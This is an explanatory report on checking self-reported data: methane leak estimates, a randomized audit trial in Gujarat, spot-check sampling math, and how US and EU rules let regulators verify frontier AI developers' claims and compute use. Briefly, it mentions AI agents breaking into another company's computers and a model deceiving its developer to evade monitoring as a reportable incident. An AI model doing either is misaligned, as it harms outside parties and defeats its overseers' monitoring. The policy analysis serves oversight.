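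Instruments on aircraft can measure the methane more directly by detecting how it absorbs light. Analysts then use the size of the plume and the wind speed to estimate how fast a site is leaking. Researchers led by Evan Sherwin combined about a million such site measurements from 15 aerial campaigns, covering six regions that produce 52 percent of the country's onshore oil and 29 percent of its gas.

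Estimated methane emissions equalled 0.75 percent of gas production in one region and 9.63 percent in another. The average was about 3 percent, about three times the loss rate in the EPA's national inventory. That amounts to roughly 6.2 million tons of methane a year.

Much of the gap may come from a few very large leaks. In 11 of the 15 campaigns, fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 leak 200 kilograms an hour, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. If engineers set an emission factor by measuring 50 random sites, they have about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten large leaks. If they miss them, they would estimate 1,000 kilograms an hour, about a third of the true total, even if every operator reported its equipment honestly.

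The aerial estimate has its own weaknesses. The aircraft cannot detect small leaks, so the researchers simulated these from other measurements. Sherwin told The Durango Herald that the team had only daytime measurements and that emissions might be lower at night. He also said the team had not calculated a national average. The comparison is therefore between six regions and the whole country, and the true national gap will be smaller if those regions leak more than the rest.

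Separate measurements by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that has long pressed for methane rules, also support the conclusion that the inventory is too low. EDF found emissions more than four times the EPA's estimates. Loss rates ranged from less than 1 percent of gas production in some regions to nearly 8 percent in others. Before calculating these rates, EDF subtracted methane from coal mines and other sources outside the oil and gas industry. Aircraft measure all the methane in the air, so without this step the rates would include emissions from nearby mines.

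The EPA also runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects reports from individual facilities. In September 2025 it proposed to end reporting for most types of facility and to suspend the remaining oil and gas reports until 2034. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, the agency had not made a final decision by late October 2026, and more than 8,000 facilities still had to report. On 14 October the EPA postponed the deadline for 2025 reports from 30 October 2026 to 10 March 2027, partly because its reporting software was not ready. EDF and another environmental group sued over the delay on 22 October.

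If the reports end, aircraft can still measure a region's methane, but researchers will lose much of the information they need to explain the measurements. A facility's report can show which equipment it has and how it calculated its emissions. Without the report, researchers who find a large plume cannot tell whether the operator had reported it, used a poor emission factor or left the source out.

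### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state's pollution control board. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some AI developers also choose and pay the assessors of their models.

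Audit prices also imply that many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system. The researchers worked with the board and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it.

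| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Spot checks | None that auditors knew of | 20 percent of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year |

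Staff from engineering colleges did the spot checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the trial, they also checked some plants under the usual system, whose auditors did not know this would happen. The researchers could then see how far each system's reports differed from a second measurement.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in smoke), but spot checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit for 73 percent of plants, but only 19 percent of spot-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

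Advance notice of the auditor's visit probably does not explain why the auditor's reading differed from the later spot check. Plants could have run their filters properly on the day of the visit, in which case both readings could be correct. But auditors under the new system also arranged their visits in advance, and they reported higher pollution. Emissions also vary from day to day, so it is hard to see how so many plants could have kept theirs just below the limit.

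Better auditors did not explain the change either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants randomly assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest reduction compared with the variation between plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent.

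The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the increase in the share of readings within the limits. A few extremely high readings at plants under the usual system also made the average reduction larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

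The plants that polluted most risked the most from accurate reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. About one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the trial. In the condition for truthful reporting, *p* × *F* > *g*, the penalty *F* already existed, and the new audits raised *p*, the chance of detection. If the board had never acted on violations, accurate readings would have given plants little reason to reduce their pollution.

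The trial tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the trial had no randomly chosen comparison group without them. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. And if plants could choose their auditors, an auditor who faced spot checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

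Gujarat adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, the board's software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board approved on-site checks in 2012 but had not introduced them by 2019. Its officials instead reviewed the auditors' reports themselves. The version in use lacked the measurements that could reveal a false reading, although J-PAL describes the board as having adopted the tested reforms across the state. Without those measurements, the effect on honesty may be considerably smaller than 80 percent.

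### How many spot checks are enough?

Spot checks work well against common fraud and poorly against rare fraud. Suppose a share *s* of all reports is false, and an inspector checks *n* reports chosen at random. Each report is true with probability 1 − *s*. The probability that two are both true is (1 − *s*)², and the probability that all *n* are true is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false report is therefore

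1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of reports are false and the inspector checks 59 at random, the probability of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed for the same probability rises quickly as false reports become rarer.

| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 29 percent | 9 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
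| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

For rare fraud, the number of checks needed is close to 3 divided by *s*. Nine checks would probably have exposed Gujarat's old audit system, but finding a falsehood that occurs once in a thousand reports takes nearly 3,000. Aircraft are useful for detecting methane leaks for the same reason. If 1 percent of sites have very large leaks, an inspector who visits 100 random sites has a 37 percent chance of finding none, whereas an aircraft can survey thousands of sites.

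The formula assumes that the inspector chooses reports at random. The FCC's staff instead picked out suspicious filings. The assumption also fails if a company can keep some sites off the list the inspector chooses from.

The company must also have no warning of the check. If it knows which report or site the inspector will check, it can correct that report or clean up that site and leave its other reports false. American nursing homes, for instance, had unusually high staffing around their annual inspections.

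Finally, inspectors must recognise a false report when they check one. If they do so only half the time, the share of checks that expose a false report falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and they need 119 checks instead of 59. If they reread forged laboratory reports and notice the forgery one time in ten, they need about 600. Taking a new soil sample may cost much more than rereading the file, but it can still be the cheaper way to find the fraud.

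The total number of reports has little effect on how many an inspector needs to check, unless the total is small. If a company files only 100 reports and five are false, 45 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one, because each report found to be true makes the remaining ones more likely to be false. An inspector may need more checks if the false reports are clustered. If one dishonest contractor wrote all of them, an inspector who checks 59 reports from three other contractors learns almost nothing about the dishonest one.

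An authority needs far fewer checks to deter a habitual liar than to find an occasional lie. Suppose an auditor reports one reading from each of 15 plants, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of checking each reading and always recognise a false one. The auditor has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection if he falsifies one reading, but less than a 4 percent chance (0.8¹⁵) if he falsifies all 15.

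If 59 random checks find no false reports, an authority can be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of all reports are false, but it can't conclude that none are. Estimating the share precisely takes more checks. An authority that expects about 5 percent of reports to be false and wants an estimate within 2 percentage points needs roughly 460.

### How to read a disagreement between two sources

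A second measurement that differs from a company's report is a reason to investigate, and several explanations are possible besides a lie.

| Possible explanation | What to examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | The rule each source used to count | A provider lists a home it could connect next week, but its website shows no service today |
| Different times or places | When and where each source measured | Aircraft measured methane by day in six regions, while the inventory covers the whole country all year |
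| An error in the second source | How often it is wrong in known cases | A website does not recognise a correctly written address |
| An honest error in the report | Whether errors fall in both directions | An operator applies a published average to an unusually leaky site |
| A deliberate falsehood | Whether errors follow the reporter's interests | Auditors' readings cluster just below the legal limit |

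When two data collections disagree, the best first step is to compare their definitions, because this is easy to do and different definitions can account for very large gaps. Even two collections by the same agency may count different things. POTs and PANs' *New Rules for FCC Maps*, by a telecommunications consultant, describes how the FCC's map included some types of customer, but the form on which providers report their customers left them out. The FCC later ordered both collections to use the same definition of broadband.

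Errors in the second source matter most when false reports are rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of reports are false, and a check flags all of them but also 1 percent of the true ones. Among 3,000 reports, it would flag about 3 false ones and 30 true ones. An authority that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse about ten companies for each one it caught. Authorities should therefore repeat the measurement, preferably by another method, before accusing anyone.

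The direction of the errors is useful evidence of intent, but does not prove it. Careless mistakes should sometimes hurt the reporter and sometimes help it. If nearly all the errors help, the reporter may be lying, but a bad emission factor or a definition like the old census-block rule can also push every honest report in the same direction.

Duflo and colleagues had stronger evidence of falsification, because the clustered readings, the low fees and the firms' different reports under the two systems all suggested it. To show that a particular auditor had lied, an investigator would still need to examine that auditor's records. A missing laboratory invoice, for instance, would suggest that he never sent off the sample whose result he reported.

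## What must AI developers report, and who holds the originals?

In Gujarat, an inspector who doubted an auditor's reading could go to the same chimney and measure again. A regulator often has nothing comparable to measure when it doubts a report from a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The developer trained the model, tested it and wrote the report, and most of the evidence is on computers that the developer owns or rents.

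### Seven kinds of record

A regulator would want to know at least seven things about a frontier developer. Someone outside the company may have a second record of some of them.

| Fact | Original record | Possible second record |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Logs of which chips ran, for how long and on what | A cloud company's bills, if the developer rents its chips |
| Training data | Stored datasets and the code that filtered them | Data sellers' contracts, and websites' logs of visits by the developer's software |
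| Test results | Logs of each question and answer | An outside tester's logs, or a repeat of the test on the released model |
| Models used only inside the company | Internal logs and staff messages | Usually none, apart from what employees remember |
| Security | Access logs and lists of who can copy the model | Logs of a cloud host or security contractor |
| Incidents | Logs of the model's actions and notes from the investigation | The victim's logs, if the model reached someone else's computers |
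| Use by customers | Accounts and stored conversations | Customers' own copies, and records of cloud companies that resell the model |

Many of these second records are incomplete. A cloud company's bill may show that a developer rented 50,000 chips for three months, but not how much of that time went into training one model rather than running experiments or answering customers. The bill alone therefore can't confirm the model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so for much of their work there is no such bill. Some cloud companies have also invested in their customers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so their records are less independent than a hospital's bill for a nursing home resident's broken hip.

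Test results are easier to check once a model is on sale. Anyone with an account can give it the same public mathematics exam that the developer used, so someone would probably soon notice a badly inflated score. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to repeat, because developers often run them before training ends or on a version without the safeguards that customers get. The developer's logs may be the only evidence of what the tested version did.

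A model that only the developer's staff use is the hardest to check, since no customers can notice a problem. Even the developer may lack a reliable original record of a security breach. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and then erases the access log, the developer can honestly report that nobody broke in. Incidents sometimes leave better evidence outside the developer, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

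### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a figure for training compute, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and it issued its first binding requests for information that month.

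California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part in them.

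Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. This improves on having no information about internal models, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment.

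SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute, even though that figure determines whether the act applies to a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The act counts both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. If the developer overlooks half of the second stage, the total falls to 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the model appears exempt. The act also does not specify whether to count the compute another model used to write some of the training data. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and consider several factors, including whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

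The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

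New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further with SB 315. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the act requires developers to publish frameworks and reports on new models, and to undergo annual audits by independent third parties. The audits begin in 2028. The Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such audits, advised Illinois lawmakers on the wording.

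In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

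Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the act does not require an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. A developer might still want one, because a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence if someone sues the developer for harm.

### The White House accord

The US federal government relies on AI developers' promises. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary review of some frontier models before release.

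On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement of principles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will then assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members will receive all the reports.

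The accord leaves most of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify one way of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes an acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

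Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, but will learn only as much about the auditor's findings as the company or the auditor chooses to release.

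### Comparing the powers

| Rule | What the developer reports | Can the authority see the underlying records? | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request, a public summary of training data, serious incidents | Yes, and it can test the model | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, incidents | The act gives no right to inspect them | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
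| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits from 2028 | An independent auditor checks compliance | The Transparency Coalition gives no figure |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | No | None for developers, but an auditor can lose its designation or registration |
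| White House accord | Plans for controls, announced publicly | No, audit reports go to the company's board | None |

The most important difference is the right to see the originals. The European Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand the model's source code and access to the model through a software connection. An official who doubts a reported test result could ask for the logs and repeat the test. The Commission still needs people who can read the logs and run the test, and it can only ask about models it knows exist.

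California's officials have fewer ways to check what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over false ones, but SB 53 does not authorize either to examine a developer's logs or test its model. The attorney general can subpoena records under other state laws, though prosecutors usually need some reason to open an investigation. A developer may also black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes. It must explain why and keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence for a lawsuit, but the act does not require it to send that version to the state.

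Regulators' best leads may come from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the act. An older law protects other employees. When a model never leaves the company, an employee may be the only witness to a problem, so these protections can give regulators information that no reporting form could. But because these reports are voluntary, a lack of them is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

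The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $50 million by releasing a model early, and falsely states that it has completed a safety test. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected penalty under SB 53 is at most $200,000 for one violation. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would be at most $1 million. In Europe, where the maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million for this developer, the expected penalty could reach $120 million, which is more than the developer would gain by lying. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. A developer caught lying would also risk its reputation and its contracts, which may worry it far more than California's fine.

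SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. A company that spends heavily on training before it earns $500 million a year could therefore break this rule without owing a civil penalty under the act. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the attorney general may need internal records to prove that a false statement falls outside this exemption.

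It also matters who receives an auditor's findings. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. An organisation designated under SB 813 must send the state an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include what it found at any developer. Under the accord, findings go to the company's own board. Illinois's act has rules for publishing audit results, which could make its audits much more useful to a regulator than the ones companies have promised the White House.

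SB 813 allows the audited company to pay its auditor at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. An auditor may still go easy on a company to be hired again, as auditors did in Gujarat. AB 1405 forbids an auditor from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred the auditor from working there for 12 months afterwards.

The Transparency Coalition expects concern for their reputations to keep AI auditors honest, as it does accountants. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen had the same reputation to lose when it approved the accounts, and Enron was paying it.

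### Trust but verify

The slogan of California's approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from experts. The report found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended that companies publish information to clear standards and that others check it. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm and giving outside evaluators a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing models in good faith. It did not endorse any particular bill.

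In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defended this approach a year after SB 53 passed. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be useless or harmful, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. Asking developers for reports produces some evidence at once. Developers also hold much of the technical expertise, and a state office could not write good tests for a model it has never seen.

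Trade secrets are another reason to begin with reports. Rivals could learn from a description of how a developer trained its model, and details of its security could help a thief. SB 53 lets companies redact such details from public documents and exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. But officials may pass incident reports to other agencies, so a developer still takes some risk by being candid.

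A published claim is also useful before anyone can check it, because it records what the company said and when. If logs or a witness later contradict the claim, the attorney general can sue over it. Before SB 53, several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and any of them could have stopped. The legislature found that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry.

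The Carnegie report goes too far, however, when it says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". SB 53 lets them receive claims, punish false ones and hear from employees. It includes the expert report's whistleblower protections and incident reporting but no safe harbour for outside evaluators, and it requires developers only to say how they use third parties. The Carnegie report acknowledges part of this gap. It says California should strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such research could happen largely inside the companies, where outsiders have the fewest records.

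Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the report, they completed the work before moving. The moves do not refute its arguments, but they show that developers and regulators recruit from the same small pool of experts.

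The slow timetable for auditing weakens one argument for California's laws, that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Developers' duties under SB 53 began in January 2026, but the criteria for auditors are due two years later and the register a year after that. If AI changes that fast, three years is too long to wait for people qualified to check developers' reports. For half a century, the oil industry's free statistics gave American agencies little reason to build their own capacity to collect data, and a steady supply of developers' summaries could have a similar effect.

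Developers know the most about their models, but that also makes them best placed to leave something out. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to be vague, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. A broken promise to run a named test before every release is much easier to recognise than a broken promise to "consider appropriate testing". Unless the state sets a minimum level of detail, the most careful company may face the greatest legal risk.

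Trade secrets are a reason to limit publication, but they need not prevent inspection. The Interstate Commerce Commission's examiners read railroads' ledgers, and the Energy Information Administration holds oil companies' confidential returns. An AI inspector could likewise read test logs at the developer's office without taking a copy. The inspector would need good security, and the company would have to accept some risk of a leak, particularly of material about weapons. Both are easier to justify for a disputed test result than for a complete copy of the model.

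California could close much of the gap by giving officials the right to demand the original records behind a few randomly chosen summaries. Suppose eight large developers each send four summaries of internal risks a year, and officials examine the records behind eight of the 32. If only one summary is false, they have a 25 percent chance of picking it. If one company falsifies all four of its summaries, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 70 percent. With so few summaries, officials could even check them all if they had enough staff who could understand the logs and notice when some were missing.

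## Can outsiders measure how much computing AI developers use?

Officials who ask for a developer's logs may not notice that some are missing, but outsiders can check computing use more easily than most of what developers report. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that someone has to buy, house, power and cool, and other companies keep records of much of this. US agencies have begun to collect some of these records, mainly because voters worry about electricity bills.

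### The federal survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency that Congress created after the 1970s oil crisis, has never managed to count how much electricity data centres use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes two failed attempts. In a 2021 pilot study, the agency contacted 50 facilities and got nine usable responses. In 2024, it used an emergency procedure to survey cryptocurrency miners, which run another type of data centre. Two of them sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had.

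Margot Paez, a bitcoin researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Utility Dive that miners were wary of the agency's motives and that a university should run the survey instead. She proposed her own laboratory, so she had an interest in the outcome. Still, the miners evidently saw no benefit in having a government agency make their figures believable, which the oil companies of the 1970s had wanted.

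In March 2026 the agency tried again with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that run data centres there and asked each to report on at least one centre. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. A company with ten sites in a region could satisfy the request by describing one, so the answers can't add up to a regional total.

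Tristan Abbey (2026), the head of the EIA, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the pilots were voluntary because of the type of federal approval the agency was using. He planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by 30 September, and then run a mandatory national survey.

The agency proposed that survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every US data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt (MW). The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend around nine hours on each response. The survey would start in 2027 with data for the previous year, and the EIA would publish only aggregate figures. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget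 office.

It is not yet certain that companies will have to answer. The November notice, as Voltgrid News describes it, leaves this open. Abbey's letter suggests that they will, and the EIA already has the legal power to compel answers from major energy consumers. But he wrote only that the agency "currently" planned a mandatory survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, prematurely treated the requirement as settled. If the form is voluntary, the nine responses in 2021 suggest that few companies will answer.

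The EIA also needs a complete list of data centres. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* cites general estimates of about 5,000 in the United States. Many of these may be smaller than 1 MW, and some estimates may count each building on a campus separately. The agency's definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Until someone reconciles the lists, nobody can say whether 1,400 respondents would amount to a census.

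Even a complete survey would be of limited use to an AI regulator. The law that protects confidential statistics would stop the EIA from passing on one company's answers for enforcement. The data centre's operator fills in the form, and it may rent space to an AI developer whose work it cannot see. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a proposal from an advocacy group, would require data centres to report the electricity used for training separately from that used for inference (running a finished model). The EIA's notice does not list the survey questions, so it is unclear whether the form makes this distinction.

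### The Texas audit

Texas got a far better response. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the state's main grid, sent developers a survey of more than 250 questions about electricity, water, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. By 3 December 2026, 95 percent of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. These companies had good reason to answer because they want ERCOT to connect them to the grid, whereas the facilities that the EIA contacted in 2021 needed nothing from it.

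ERCOT had promised to publish only aggregate results. It later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December only six had indicated they were willing. Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, thought companies might be reluctant to reveal exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish the county instead. Publication remains optional, and the state will not name the projects that refuse.

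ERCOT plans to present its findings on 17 December and release the individual answers it has permission to publish in January. A company may refuse permission because it fears protesters or competitors, so a refusal is not evidence of a false answer. But outsiders can check an individual answer against a satellite image or a water bill, which they can't do with a statewide total.

Many of the audit's electricity figures are also forecasts, because it surveys projects that are asking to connect to the grid (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT can check deeds and permits to see whether a project is real, but it can't meter electricity use until the site opens. The governor's accompanying moratorium excludes sites that already had approval to connect, sites that generate all their own power and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public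 Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

### Meters, shipments and satellite images

Utilities already measure most data centres' electricity use to bill for it. The utility loses money if the reading is too low, and the customer overpays if it is too high, so both have a reason to correct errors. A meter reading is therefore stronger evidence than an answer on a survey form.

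The EIA (2025) collects sales figures from utilities, but the figures group customers into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so a data centre's electricity can be counted in the same total as a supermarket's. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make utilities report sales to data centres separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November and sent it to the House (WXXI News, *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns*, 2026). 商傳媒 reported that Congress completed passage on 1 December, but this needs confirmation.

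Grid operators have a more detailed source. PJM, which runs the grid in Chicago and across much of the Midwest and the East Coast, started a registry of large users on 12 October 2026. It defines a large user as one that needs 50 MW or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* notes that utilities must supply the entries. This gives the registry source independence, because data centres do not report on themselves. The registry exists to prevent power shortages, and an AI regulator would need a legal right to use it. Contracts between utilities and data centres are often confidential.

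Equipment sellers' records are another source of data. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, use shipments of computing equipment to estimate how much electricity US data centres use. They multiply the number of devices by the electricity each uses in a year, then add the electricity used for cooling. For 2030 they estimate 649 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh.

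They also changed one assumption at a time. Assuming that more specialised chips are installed raised the estimate by 15 TWh, while assuming that AI servers work harder and draw more power when idle raised it by 133 TWh. The size of each effect depends on how far they moved the assumption, but the results suggest that even an exact count of chips would leave a lot of uncertainty about how much computing the chips do.

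A regulator could ask Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips how many chips they delivered to a particular developer. Google designs its own chips, so no other chip designer has records of selling them to Google, although outside manufacturers still make them. Sales records also don't show who uses chips that a buyer rents out, resells or smuggles abroad.

Data centres are hard to hide, and a Harvard-led team used the locations and building footprints of 403 very large ones in the US to estimate their electricity use. The estimate was 82 TWh a year, according to Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*, with a range of 68 to 99, according to TechRadar. The team's 142 sites in Virginia used about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller of electricity, estimated that data centres bought 28 percent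 of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in a year.

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The researchers counted only very large sites that they could verify, while Dominion counted its data centre customers of all sizes. Dominion also divided by its own sales rather than the whole state's, and used a later year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images, permits and company announcements to study individual AI data centres. It looks closely at cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If a site has 100 cooling units that can each remove 1 MW of heat, its computers can draw up to about 100 MW. The limit is lower if some units are spares. Air permits for backup generators give a second estimate, though an operator may install more generators than it needs.

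Thermal images obtained by outsiders have contradicted an official account of a data centre. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Tennessee, said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at a site belonging to the AI developer xAI were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, commissioned images that showed at least 33 giving off heat. The utility's meter would not have settled the question, because electricity from turbines on the site does not pass through it. The Harvard team left out sites with off-grid gas power because it lacked meter data for them.

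### From electricity to training compute

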